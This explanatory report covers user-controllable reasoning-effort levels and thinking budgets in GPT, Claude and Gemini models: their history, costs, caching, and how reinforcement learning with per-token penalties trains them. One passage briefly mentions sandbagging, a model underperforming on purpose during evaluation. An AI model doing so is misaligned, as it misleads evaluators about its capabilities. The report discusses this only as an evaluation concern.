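# Reasoning effort and thinking budgets as user-controllable settings in frontier AI models

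## What are reasoning-effort settings and thinking budgets?

A reasoning-effort setting lets the user of an AI language model choose how much work the model puts into a request. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all offer one for their GPT, Claude and Gemini models, usually as a short list of levels that starts at low or below and ends at high or max. A thinking budget serves the same purpose, but the user sets a target number of reasoning tokens instead of choosing a level. Both settings change how much text the model produces in reaching its answer, and therefore how long the user waits and how much the request costs, but they leave the model's weights (the numbers fixed by training) the same.

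### Tokens, reasoning models and written steps

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A model generates its output one token at a time. It takes in all the text so far, computes the next token, adds it to the end, and repeats. Developers charge by the token, at a higher rate for output than for input.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write intermediate reasoning before it answers. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and the pieces that make it up are reasoning tokens. OpenAI says its models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, depending on the problem's complexity. Writing them takes inference compute, which is the computation used to run a trained model rather than to train it. An effort setting lets the user influence how much inference compute a request gets.

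The usual explanation for why writing helps a language model compute starts with the network's structure. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which pass their input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. Within one pass, a transformer can do an enormous amount of work in parallel but only a limited number of steps in sequence, because each layer can build only on the layer below. A longer question adds parallel work but no sequential steps. The model gets more sequential steps by writing a token and reading it back in, which allows another full pass through the layers.

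When five cards are rearranged according to a list of a hundred instructions, their final arrangement depends on every instruction, in order. A model that writes out the arrangement after each instruction only has to apply one instruction per step, while a model that must give the final arrangement immediately has to process the whole list in a single pass through its layers. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) ran essentially this test in *Ceiling of a Task*, training small transformers on lists of 8 to 128 such operations. Models that learned to write the running result solved lists of every length, but their accuracy fell to chance when the researchers erased the written steps just before the answer. Models that never learned to write steps solved only short lists, though those with more layers could solve somewhat longer ones.

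*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a fixed-depth transformer that writes T intermediate steps can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit (a network of simple logic gates) of size T can solve. Without those steps, the same transformer can solve only problems that constant-depth circuits can solve, which is a much smaller class. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) draws the practical conclusion that a model should need its written reasoning for tasks that benefit from a lot of sequential computation.

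Results like these concern what happens as problems grow without bound, so experiments are needed to tell whether a particular exam question requires written steps. In tests on two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH-500 and AIME, He and colleagues erased the reasoning of open reasoning models before the models answered, and accuracy dropped by between 0.52 and 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. Shuffling the sentences of the reasoning did not lower accuracy, but shuffling its individual tokens lowered it as much as erasing the reasoning did. This is strong evidence that the content of the reasoning matters. It is weaker evidence about effort settings, because a model whose reasoning is erased just before it answers is in a different position from one that answers briefly from the start.

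*When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) tests something closer to the choice a user makes. Three small open models answered the same questions both directly, within 32 or 64 tokens on most tests, and with step-by-step reasoning, within 2,048 tokens. On two mathematics benchmarks, step-by-step reasoning raised scores by 54 to 68 percentage points. The largest model, Qwen-2.5-32B, went from 39.9% to 93.8% on grade-school word problems. On two multiple-choice tests, one of general knowledge and one of school science, the gain was between 0 and 4.6 points. On programming, the largest model gained 23 points and the smallest lost 29. None of these models has a built-in reasoning phase, so the figures shouldn't be used to predict how a frontier model performs at low and high effort. They do suggest that extra reasoning is likely to help when each step depends on the result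 of the one before.

Models also differ in how much they have to write. An OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra found that newer models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out the intermediate steps, Inc. Russia reported in November 2026. According to the same report, earlier OpenAI work found that a fairly small model reasoning at length can sometimes match a stronger one that reasons briefly, though the long reasoning takes more computation.

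### Four controls that people confuse

Users and evaluators have at least four ways to limit how much work a model does. These are easy to confuse because three of them are set as a number of tokens, but they differ in what they count and how strict they are.

| Control | What it covers | How firm it is | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort level | The work put into a request, with no token count | Guidance to the model | There is no limit to reach |
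| Thinking budget | Reasoning tokens in one model call | A target; the model may miss it | The model usually moves on to its answer, early or late |
| Output cap | Everything the model generates in one call | Hard | Generation stops, finished or not |
| Total token budget | All tokens over a whole task, across many calls | Advisory or hard, depending on the system | The model winds up its work, or the software ends the attempt |

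An **effort level** is a named or numeric setting that tells a model how much work to put into a request without fixing a token count. Anthropic's guide to the setting, *Effort*, describes it as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Anthropic's *Steering thinking* explains that the company's system writes the chosen level into the prompt the model reads before it starts. The model has learned in training to respond to the level. At the low setting, it will still reason about a hard enough problem, but less than it would at a higher one. Google's *New Gemini API updates for Gemini 3* likewise presents the levels as relative guidelines, not guarantees of a particular number of tokens.

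Many current models combine the effort level with adaptive thinking, a mode in which the model decides for each request whether to think and for how long. Higher effort makes the model more likely to think, and to think for longer. At low effort, a simple factual question may get an immediate answer, while a difficult debugging task may still lead to long reasoning. According to Anthropic, effort on Claude models affects every kind of output, including calls to tools such as a search engine or a command line, and lower effort leads to fewer and terser calls. On Claude Fable 5.2, however, effort barely changes the length of replies.

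The same effort level can produce different amounts of thinking on different models, even within one family. Anthropic warns that the levels of Claude Sonnet 5.5 don't produce the same amount of thinking as the levels of the same names on Claude Sonnet 5. If a user doesn't choose a level, the default applies, and it can also differ between models. The default is high on Claude Opus 5 but medium on Claude Opus 5.5, so a user who relies on the default and switches from Opus 5 to Opus 5.5 also lowers the effort by one level.

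A **thinking budget** is the number of tokens that serves as the limit or target for reasoning in one model call, and it is usually not strictly enforced. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* calls the number a target, and a Claude model may stop well short of it. Google warns that a Gemini model may use more or fewer tokens than its budget, and Google Cloud describes the budget as a soft upper limit. On some Gemini models, a budget of zero turns thinking off. Thinking budgets are being phased out. Anthropic's recent models reject them, and Google recommends levels instead for Gemini 3 models.

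The **output cap** is the control that forces the model to stop. It is a hard limit on the tokens a model generates in one call, including both its reasoning and the visible answer. Developers set a maximum, which is 128,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and users can set a lower cap to keep costs down.

A token cap that would comfortably fit the answer can still be too low, because reasoning counts toward it. OpenAI warns in its guide to reasoning models that the model can use up the whole cap on reasoning before it writes any visible text. The user then gets a response with the status "incomplete" and no text, and still pays for the input and the reasoning. OpenAI's sample code for handling this requests a short script at medium effort with a cap of 300 tokens, and includes a message in case the model runs out while still reasoning. The company recommends reserving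 at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output when first trying these models.

Raising the effort therefore makes a truncated answer more likely unless the cap is raised too. When truncation occurs, Anthropic suggests either raising the cap or lowering the effort, depending on whether the request needed the reasoning. Someone who scores a test without checking for truncation will count these empty responses as wrong answers, even though the model was cut off before it could answer.

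A **total token budget** is used for longer tasks. When a model acts as an agent, for instance to find and fix a fault in a large program, the task may take hundreds of calls to the model. Software called a harness gives the model tools, feeds back the results and decides when the attempt ends. The full sequence of reasoning, tool calls and results in one attempt is called a trajectory. A total token budget is meant to limit the whole trajectory, whereas an output cap applies to each call separately.

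The token budget described in Anthropic's *Task budgets* is advisory. Anthropic's server inserts a running countdown into the conversation, which the model uses to prioritize its work and finish in an orderly way. The model may exceed the budget if stopping in the middle of an action would do more harm than finishing it. If the budget is clearly too small, such as 20,000 tokens for a coding job of several hours, a Claude model may decline to start, drastically reduce the scope of the job, or stop early with part of it done. Anthropic advises users who get unexpected refusals to raise the budget before looking for other causes.

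Evaluators tend to use stricter limits. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, publishes an evaluation program called Inspect. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* describes a token limit that ends the attempt once the model has used its allowance. Inspect then scores whatever the model has produced, nearly always as incorrect. Running out of tokens can therefore produce a tidy partial report under one system and a recorded failure under the other.

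Token budgets also differ in which tokens they count, so "a budget of a million tokens" means little without that detail. A harness normally resends the whole conversation with every call, because the model keeps no memory between calls. Anthropic's countdown excludes the resent tokens. In its worked example, an agent makes three calls against a budget of 100,000 tokens, and the countdown falls to 95,000, then 88,200, then 81,000, for a total of 19,000 tokens used. Inspect counts all tokens by default, including input. If it counted every resent token in that example, its total would be about 35,800. The gap widens as a conversation grows, so Inspect also lets evaluators count only output tokens.

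### Who pays for the reasoning

Users pay for reasoning tokens but rarely see them. OpenAI hides them and bills them as output. Google can show a summary but charges for the full reasoning, and Anthropic charges the same whether the user sees a summary or nothing. Users do get a count of the reasoning tokens. In Anthropic's sample usage record, 312 of a response's 348 output tokens are thinking, so roughly nine tenths of the output charge is for text the user never sees in full.

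Suppose output costs $10 per million tokens. That is the price OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Sol, while GPT-6 Astra costs five times as much. A request that takes 2,000 reasoning tokens and returns a 500-token answer uses 2,500 output tokens:

2,500 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.025

Now let the model reason for 20,000 tokens and return an answer of the same length:

20,500 × $10 / 1,000,000 = $0.205

The second answer costs 8.2 times as much, but a user couldn't tell that from its length. If a 20,000-token output cap had cut the second request off during its reasoning, the user would have paid $0.20 for an empty response. These figures exclude input costs, which grow in a long conversation because recent Claude models keep the thinking from earlier turns in the context and Anthropic bills it again as input.

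The rest of this report begins with whether more expensive answers are also better. To find out, evaluators run an effort sweep, giving the same model the same test at every effort level. They then plot the scores against the tokens or money spent. The resulting performance curve can climb steadily, flatten early or even turn down.

Effort settings also make it less clear what "the capability of this model" means. If a model fails a task at low effort, it may lack the ability, or it may have stopped too soon. It might even have underperformed on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Evaluators try to bring out a model's best performance, a process they call elicitation, and they now also have to choose an effort level before they can claim to have found it.

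## Which controls do developers offer, and how have they changed since 2024?

OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, came out in September 2024 and did not let users control how long it thought. That December, OpenAI made the full o1 model available to developers with a `reasoning_effort` parameter that could be set to low, medium or high. Anthropic and Google started with token budgets instead, and in November 2025 both began replacing them with levels. By late 2026 the three companies offer similar sets of levels, but the same level name can still mean different things at different companies.

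### From levels to budgets and back

OpenAI has kept its parameter but changed the available levels several times. According to Microsoft's *ReasoningEffort type*, a reference page for developers who use OpenAI's models through Microsoft, every model before GPT-5.1 defaulted to medium. GPT-5.1, released in November 2025, introduced a level called none, which turns reasoning off, and made it the default. Developers who switched from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 without ever setting a level therefore went from medium reasoning to no reasoning. OpenAI later went back to medium, which is the default on GPT-5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. It also added a higher level, xhigh, with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model released in November 2025, and has since added max above that.

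Anthropic introduced its first control with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. The same model could answer at once or think first, and developers who turned thinking on had to set a budget of at least 1,024 tokens. Google followed in April 2025 with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Google's *Thinking* lists the budgets that each Gemini 2.5 model accepts, which are up to 24,576 tokens on Flash and from 128 to 32,768 on the larger Pro. If the developer sets no budget, the model decides how much to think, up to 8,192 tokens. Because this is a third of Flash's maximum and a quarter of Pro's, developers who want the most reasoning from either model have to set a higher budget.

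Both companies changed their controls within a week of each other in November 2025. Google introduced a `thinking_level` parameter with Gemini 3, at first with little more than a choice between low and high. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 with an effort parameter. Opus 4.5 is a transitional model because it accepts both an effort level and a thinking budget. Anthropic advises developers to set the effort level for the task first, then set a budget to match the depth of reasoning the task needs.

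Anthropic introduced adaptive thinking with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and deprecated thinking budgets at the same time. Budgets still worked then, but Anthropic's later models return an error if a request contains one. Opus 4.6 also gained a max effort level. The xhigh level, which sits between high and max, first appeared on Opus 4.7, so a few Claude models have max but no xhigh.

Google has been less strict, advising against budgets from Gemini 3 on but still accepting them. One of its own code samples sends a budget of 1,024 tokens to Gemini 3.5 Flash. A request fails if it contains both a level and a budget. Google Cloud also rejects requests that send a level to a Gemini 2.5 model, but Google's *Gemini thinking* shows that the newer Interactions interface offers low, medium and high on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash.

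### Why budgets gave way to levels

Google says it introduced the new parameter because levels are a simpler way to configure the budget. With a budget, the user has to guess how many tokens a problem needs before it is solved. Few people know whether a contract review calls for 3,000 tokens of reasoning or 15,000, and most would find it easier to say that the review matters more than a quick reply.

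Anthropic describes adaptive thinking as a good fit for workloads that mix trivial and complex requests, and for long agentic tasks where the amount of reasoning needed changes from step to step. An agent repairing a program might need a lot of reasoning to plan the repair and almost none to read a test result. A single budget for every call would suit neither step. With an effort level, the developer sets a general preference and the model decides how much to reason at each step. Anthropic reports that the model usually does most of its reasoning on the first request after new user input, and that it may skip thinking on requests that only process tool results, even at the max effort level.

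A model could always stop before using its full thinking budget on an easy request, so a generous budget wasted less than its size suggests, which weakens the case for levels. That case is stronger for agents, where the model now also decides whether to think between tool calls. Neither Google's announcement of levels nor Anthropic's guide to adaptive thinking compares one model's scores under both kinds of control, so the reasons they give are best read as matters of design and convenience.

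The change from budgets to levels made the cost of reasoning harder to predict. A budget gave users a rough figure, but with a level they have to measure the cost on real requests. The output cap is a poor substitute for a budget because a low cap doesn't reduce how much a Gemini model thinks. Google recommends that users who want to save money lower the level and leave the cap alone.

### The menus in late 2026

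The table lists the effort levels, default level and off switch for current models from the three companies. It includes some smaller models because they differ from the flagships on whether a user can turn thinking off.

| Model | Levels | Default effort | Can the user turn thinking off? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | low to max | OpenAI's list of defaults omits it | No |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
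| GPT-6.1 Terra | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes, with none |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | No |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | No |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | high | Only thinking before the first response, at high effort or below |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | medium | Yes, at high effort or below |
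| Gemini 4 Neon | low, medium, high, xhigh | high | The menu has no off level |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | low, medium, high | medium | The menu has no off level |

GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's newest flagship. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) dates the launch to 17 November and reports a benchmark result at xhigh effort, while OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* includes one at max. OpenAI sets a default effort level for each model. It describes medium as the default for most workloads and lists it as the default for GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It lists no default for GPT-6.2 Astra, so developers using that model are better off setting a level explicitly.

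In November 2026, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, a mid-priced model between Carbon, for the hardest projects, and Hydrogen, for fast everyday work. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* lists Neon's four effort levels, and Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* confirms that high is the default and xhigh the top. Carbon launched earlier that month with only low, medium and high, according to Newsbricks' *Google Launches Gemini 4Carbon With Advanced AI Capabilities* (2026). Google says it refines the levels with each release to make the steps between them smoother, so they are likely to change again.

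The developers give broadly similar advice on choosing a level. OpenAI suggests low for drafting, data analysis and customer support, and medium or high for coding agents and research. It recommends xhigh only for long runs, such as security reviews, where the user's own tests show a benefit that justifies the wait and the cost. Anthropic says xhigh suits coding and agentic tasks that last more than half an hour and have token budgets in the millions. At max, a Claude model can use tokens without constraint, and for Fable 5.2 Anthropic recommends this setting mainly for measuring the limit of the model's capability.

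Anthropic has lowered the effort level it suggests as a starting point for its Opus models. For coding and agentic work, it recommended xhigh on Opus 4.7 and 4.8, one level above the default, and then the default, high, on Opus 5. On Opus 5.5 the default is medium. Google similarly lowered the default in its Flash line, from high on Gemini 3 Flash to medium on Gemini 3.5 Flash and its successors. A lower default doesn't necessarily produce worse answers, because the newer model may need less reasoning and developers can change what a level means between versions.

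Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have used a wider range of controls. In OpenAI's gpt-oss models of August 2025, a line in the system prompt (the instructions placed before the conversation) sets reasoning to low, medium or high. Alibaba's Qwen3, released in April 2025, had a switch between thinking and answering directly, as well as a thinking budget. Later that year Alibaba released separate thinking and non-thinking versions. People who run such a model themselves also control the software around it, so they can interrupt the reasoning after a fixed number of tokens or insert an empty reasoning section to make the model go straight to its answer, neither of which the commercial menus in the table allow.

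### What a level covers besides thinking

The three developers define the setting differently. OpenAI says its effort parameter guides how much the model thinks. Google introduced its thinking levels to control the maximum depth of thinking before a response. Anthropic's effort setting covers the whole response, so it applies even when thinking is off.

The wider definition matters most for agents. A coding agent opens files, searches a codebase and runs tests by calling tools. At lower effort, Claude models make fewer calls, and they tend to combine several operations into one call and start work without describing a plan. At higher effort, they may explain the plan first, write fuller comments in the code and summarize their changes in detail. Some of the savings at low effort come from dropping commentary that the user may not miss, but some come from opening fewer files or running fewer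 tests, which can change the result.

Anthropic warns that Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model for high-volume work, is more likely to skip a search, skip a check or stop early when it runs at low effort with long agent instructions. It says that Opus 4.7, at lower effort levels, does only what the user asked. For tasks with several sections, Anthropic suggests pairing low effort with an explicit checklist.

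The effort setting on GPT and Gemini models probably affects tool use as well as hidden reasoning, because a model that plans less is likely to call its tools differently, however the developer defines the setting. OpenAI lists coding agents and deep research among the uses of its higher levels. Anthropic trains and documents the effect on tool use as part of the setting, while users of the other models have to find it out by testing.

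Users can also influence thinking in plain words. Anthropic suggests adding "Please think hard before responding" to a message that deserves more thought, or "Answer directly without deliberating" to a routine one. It recommends changing the effort level first and using such phrases only if that doesn't give the desired result, because their effect can depend on the exact wording. On Haiku 5.5, asking for a direct answer doesn't reliably reduce thinking.

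### Pro mode and task budgets

OpenAI offers a second control, reasoning mode, which is separate from the effort level. GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 models run in standard mode unless the user selects pro, which OpenAI recommends for difficult tasks that can tolerate a longer wait and higher token use. In pro mode the model does more work to produce one final answer, and OpenAI charges for all the tokens used in that work at the model's ordinary rates.

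The effort level still applies within each mode. GPT-6 Astra has five effort levels and two modes, which makes ten possible settings, so "GPT-6 Astra at high effort" can describe either of two. Pro used to be a separate product. GPT-5 pro, for example, had its own name and ran only at high effort, according to Microsoft. Readers of a test result could tell from the model's name that pro was in use. Now the evaluator has to report the mode as well.

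Anthropic's task budgets apply to the total tokens used in an agentic task. An effort level doesn't set that total, and an output cap limits only each individual call. For Opus 5 at xhigh or max, Anthropic suggests starting with a cap of 64,000 tokens, but an agent that made 200 calls under that cap could still generate up to 12.8 million tokens.

Task budgets in a sense bring back the token budget that Anthropic removed from thinking, but they cover tool use and answers as well as reasoning. Developers can combine a task budget with an effort level. For example, a developer might request high effort on a job with a budget of two million tokens and let the model decide which parts need the most work. Because the budget is advisory, developers who need a firm limit still have to build one into the harness.

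### Changing effort in the middle of a conversation

A long task often has a hard part followed by routine ones, so it makes sense to plan at high effort and carry out the plan at low effort. Until recently, switching levels during a conversation could be expensive because of how prompt caching works. The developer can store its processing of earlier text and charge much less to reuse it when the conversation continues, but only if that text is exactly the same. The prompt for a Claude model includes the effort level, so changing the level changes the text, and the server has to process the conversation again.

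Anthropic demonstrates the problem with a script that asks Claude Opus 5.5 three questions about the opening of *Pride and Prejudice*. The first request, at medium effort, stores 3,546 tokens in the cache. The second, at the same effort, reads them all back. The third, at low effort, reads nothing from the cache and stores all 3,546 tokens again.

The sums are small for a few pages of a novel, but they grow with the conversation. OpenAI charges $8 per million input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra and $0.40 per million for cached ones. For a conversation of 200,000 tokens:

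200,000 × $8 / 1,000,000 = $1.60

200,000 × $0.40 / 1,000,000 = $0.08

Losing the cache would make the next call's input 20 times as expensive, excluding any charge for writing to the cache. Lowering the effort to save a few thousand reasoning tokens could then cost more than it saved.

Both companies now offer a way around this. Anthropic lets developers insert a message that changes the effort level from that point on, leaving the earlier text unchanged. The feature works on Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and several other recent models. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* describes an equivalent for GPT-6, called a configuration update. The new level applies until another update replaces it, and OpenAI limits the feature to standard, single-agent requests. A single run can therefore include work at several effort levels, so a record of the starting level may not describe the whole run.

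### The disappearance of "none"

In 2025 many reasoning models could run without reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned only when a developer turned thinking on, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted a budget of zero, and GPT-5.1 did not reason by default. The strongest models of late 2026 no longer offer this option. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and both GPT-6.2 models reject requests that set effort to none, and OpenAI tells developers moving to GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol to use low instead.

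Anthropic gradually removed the option to turn thinking off. On Claude Opus 5, a developer can turn thinking off at high effort or below, but the request fails at xhigh and max. On Opus 5.5, the request fails at every effort level. Sonnet 5.5 has a partial option, `between_tools`, which lets the model respond without thinking first.

Google made thinking mandatory in its large models earlier. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a minimum budget of 128 tokens, and users can't turn thinking off on Gemini 3 Pro or 3.1 Pro. The Flash models had a level called minimal, which came close to a budget of zero, though Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide* says it "does not guarantee that thinking is off". Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash no longer offer that level.

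Smaller and cheaper models are more likely to keep the option to turn reasoning off. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 all do. OpenAI describes its `none` setting as being for voice, fast retrieval and classification, where a few seconds' delay can matter more than a better answer. Developers often choose small models for that kind of work.

The most likely explanation for the change is that adaptive thinking made the switch less necessary, since a Claude model at low effort already skips thinking on simple tasks. When Anthropic says that thinking is "always on" for Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, it means that the model may think on any request, though some responses will still contain no thinking. Users can no longer turn thinking off, so an application that needs every reply within a second has no setting on these models that guarantees that speed.

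Without an off switch, researchers also lose a useful baseline. With one, they could test the same model with and without reasoning and attribute the difference in scores to the reasoning. The lowest setting on GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 is "low", at which the model still reasons about hard problems, where the comparison would be most informative. The old switch was imperfect, however, as Google notes that text resembling reasoning may still appear in the visible answer when a user sets a Gemini 2.5 Flash budget to zero.

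## How is a model trained to follow an effort setting?

An effort level usually reaches the model as a line of text in its prompt, as with gpt-oss and Claude. The textbook author Sebastian Raschka explains in *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (2026) that this line works only if the developer has trained the model to respond to it.

The effort line is part of the text from which the model computes each token, so it can affect when the model writes the closing marker that ends its reasoning. Reasoning gets shorter if the effort line makes that marker more likely at each point, or makes the model less likely to write phrases that prolong the reasoning, such as "let me check that another way". Developers train the model to link the effort line to reasoning length using rewards, examples, or both.

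### Rewards for correct answers

Reasoning models get most of their reasoning ability from reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that earned high rewards. The Chinese developer DeepSeek published the best-known method with its R1 model in January 2025. It used problems whose answers software can check, such as math questions with known answers and programming tasks with tests. An attempt earned 1 if the final answer was correct and 0 otherwise, plus a reward for putting the reasoning between the required markers.

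In this training, the model typically writes several attempts at the same problem, and the training software compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. It then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely and those in below-average attempts less likely. For example, if correct attempts receive a reward of 1, incorrect ones receive 0, and one attempt in four is correct, the average is 0.25. The correct attempt is 0.75 above the average, and the other three are 0.25 below it.

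Developers can train a model to reason by rewarding the outcome, without grading the reasoning itself. Outcome rewards were enough for R1-Zero, an experimental version of DeepSeek's R1, to learn to work in steps, backtrack and correct its own mistakes. According to Raschka, DeepSeek also tried grading the reasoning as a training signal but gave up because it didn't help.

This reward has no penalty for length, so a correct answer scores 1 whether it takes 500 tokens or 50,000. R1 produced long responses even to simple prompts, and it had no built-in way to turn the reasoning off.

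### A price on every token

The simplest way to teach effort levels is to charge the model for each token and let the price depend on the level:

reward = correctness − λ(e) × tokens

Here e is the requested effort and λ(e) is the penalty per token at that effort. Suppose two attempts are both correct, but one uses 2,000 tokens and the other 6,000. With a penalty of 1/20,000 per token, they earn rewards of 0.90 and 0.70, so training clearly favors the shorter one. With a penalty of 1/200,000, they earn 0.99 and 0.97, so length hardly matters.

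During training, the developer pairs the line that requests low effort with a large penalty on length and the line that requests high effort with a small one. The model sees both lines many times, on all sorts of problems. It can earn the most reward only by writing less after the low-effort line and more after the high-effort line, so it learns to adjust the length of its response to the line it is given.

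In an early version of this idea, *L1* (Aggarwal and Welleck, 2025) trained models to follow a thinking budget. The prompt included a requested number of tokens, and the reward fell as the gap between the requested and actual length grew. For a given budget, this trains the model to use the same number of tokens on an easy problem as on a hard one. If training instead applies a penalty for each token, the model can use more tokens on the hard problem at the same setting.

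Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used a penalty per token to train Inkling, an open-weight model it released in July 2026. During reinforcement learning, the company varied the effort value in the system message and adjusted the penalty to match. Users can set the effort to any number from 0 up to, but not including, 1. *Thinking effort*, the company's guide for developers, maps low to 0.3, medium to 0.6, high to 0.9 and xhigh to 0.99. A value of 0 discourages reasoning but does not strictly prevent it. The company has not published the penalty values or the exact formula.

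DeepSeek has published its formula. According to *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the system prompt contains an effort value b between 1 and 100, along with a note that higher values ask for more thorough reasoning. The model makes several attempts at each problem at each of several effort values, and training compares attempts only with others made at the same value. If it compared them all together, low-effort attempts would look worse simply because their tokens cost more. The deduction for length is:

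deduction = the smaller of C and k(b) × tokens / L

C is the largest deduction an attempt can receive, and L is a reference length. The price k(b) falls exponentially as effort rises:

k(b) = k₀ × exp(−(b − b_min) / d)

The length penalty is k₀ at b_min, the lowest effort used in training, and every increase of d in effort divides it by about 2.7. DeepSeek chose an exponential because it assumes that the benefit of further reasoning also falls roughly exponentially. If so, equal increases in effort add equal amounts of reasoning on a given problem. DeepSeek calls this a simplified motivation and doesn't expect measured lengths to increase linearly with effort.

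In DeepSeek's tests on eight sets of reasoning problems, raising the effort from 25 to 100 made the average response 2.0 to 3.1 times as long. The average length rose from 4,600 tokens to 11,400 on the AIME 2026 mathematics competition, and from 29,100 to 86,100 on the harder MathArena Apex. The model wrote about two and a half times as much on Apex at effort 25 as on AIME at effort 100. Developers don't attach a token count to a level because the problem can affect the length of a response more than the setting does.

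DeepSeek trained the model on a limited set of effort values, but says that values in between produce intermediate behavior. The public service offers only three values, low (50), high (75) and max (100), so "low" is the middle of the scale. Users of the public service can't go lower, but people who run the downloadable weights can.

A model that is penalized for each token can save tokens either by skipping a step or by writing the step in fewer words. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling's reasoning became more concise during training and lost some of its grammar, though people could still follow it. The company had not asked for this change and attributes it to the pressure for efficiency alone. Token counts are therefore an imperfect measure of how much a model has reasoned, even when comparing two versions of the same model.

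### Why a token price can teach a model to give up

The numbers in this example are illustrative and don't come from any developer. Suppose the chance of solving a problem after n tokens of reasoning is 1 − exp(−n/τ), where τ measures the problem's difficulty. After τ tokens the chance is 63%, and each further token adds a little less than the one before. The expected reward is then:

1 − exp(−n/τ) − λn

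More reasoning pays for as long as the next token adds more to the chance of success than it costs. The two are equal when exp(−n/τ) / τ = λ, which gives the best length:

n = τ × ln(1/(λτ))

If λτ is 1 or more, the penalty for even the first token is at least as large as the gain from it, so the best length is zero. Otherwise, the chance of success at the best length is 1 − λτ. The table applies this to an easy problem and a hard one at two values of λ.

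| Problem | Low effort (λ = 1/20,000) | High effort (λ = 1/200,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy (τ = 2,000) | about 4,600 tokens, 90% success | about 9,200 tokens, 99% success |
| Hard (τ = 20,000) | no reasoning, no success | about 46,000 tokens, 90% success |

At low effort, the model does well on the easy problem and doesn't try the hard one. With 46,000 tokens it would have a 90% chance of solving the hard problem, but the token penalty would be 2.3 points of reward, more than the expected gain of 0.9. At high effort, the penalty for the same 46,000 tokens is 0.23. The weights and the problem are the same in both columns, so the zero in the table comes from the token penalty, not the model's ability.

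Between these two problems, the best reasoning length rises and then falls as difficulty increases. Under the low-effort token penalty, it peaks at about 7,400 tokens, for a problem with a τ of about 7,400, which the model would solve 63% of the time. On harder problems, the model does best to write less, even though they need more reasoning. A short response at low effort can therefore mean either that the problem was easy or that it needed too many tokens to be worth attempting.

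Real models learn from many attempts which kinds of problem benefit from long reasoning, rather than calculating τ, and they sometimes misjudge. Real problems also differ from the formula. Many can't be solved until the model has completed a certain number of steps, which makes short attempts even less useful. On a four-option multiple-choice question, by contrast, a guess is right a quarter of the time without any reasoning. Developers rarely publish the per-token penalties they use in training, so the example shows that the incentive can exist but not how strong it is in any particular model.

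Comparing attempts within a group can strengthen this incentive. If the model fails a hard problem four times, using 5,000, 10,000, 15,000 and 20,000 tokens, a reward based only on correctness gives every attempt 0, and the model learns nothing from the comparison. With the low-effort length penalty, the attempts score −0.25, −0.50, −0.75 and −1.00. The shortest failure is now 0.375 above average, so training makes failures like it more likely. The same happens with any reward that penalizes wrong answers for their length, as DeepSeek's published formula does.

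Developers can design the reward to weaken this effect. In one version of L1, the length term multiplies the reward for correctness, so a wrong answer gets no reward however short it is. DeepSeek's cap on the deduction may also help, though DeepSeek doesn't give its value. If the cap were 0.5 in the example above, using 60,000 tokens on the hard problem at low effort would give a 95% chance of success and a deduction of 0.5. The expected reward would be 0.45, so trying would be better than giving up. But a 10,000-token attempt would still get −0.11 on average, so a model that had already learned to make only short attempts might never learn that longer ones get a higher reward.

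The Chinese company Moonshot addressed the problem more directly in Kimi K2.5, with a method called Toggle. According to Raschka, training alternates between a phase with a token budget for each problem and a phase with the usual maximum length. Moonshot was concerned that a model trained only under a fixed budget would become concise but lose the ability to benefit from longer reasoning. It bases the budget on the lengths of the model's own correct attempts, and applies it only once the model's average accuracy on the problem has passed a threshold. In Moonshot's tests, Toggle cut the number of tokens by 25% to 30% with little change in scores.

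### Teaching levels by example

Developers can also teach a setting through supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to reproduce example responses. Each example pairs a prompt that states the effort level with a response that has the right amount of reasoning for that level. This method doesn't require a per-token penalty, but the developer needs enough suitable responses to train on.

Alibaba used examples to train Qwen3 to turn its reasoning on or off. It first trained the model to reason, through examples and then reinforcement learning. In a further round of fine-tuning called Thinking Mode Fusion, it mixed responses that contained reasoning with responses in which the reasoning section was empty. A flag in the user's message marked which kind the model should produce, and a final round of reinforcement learning strengthened the model's tendency to follow the flag.

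Turning off Qwen3's reasoning with the flag works only if the model follows the flag. A more reliable method is to have the software insert an empty reasoning section at the start of the response. This works because the model learned from its training examples that an answer follows an empty section.

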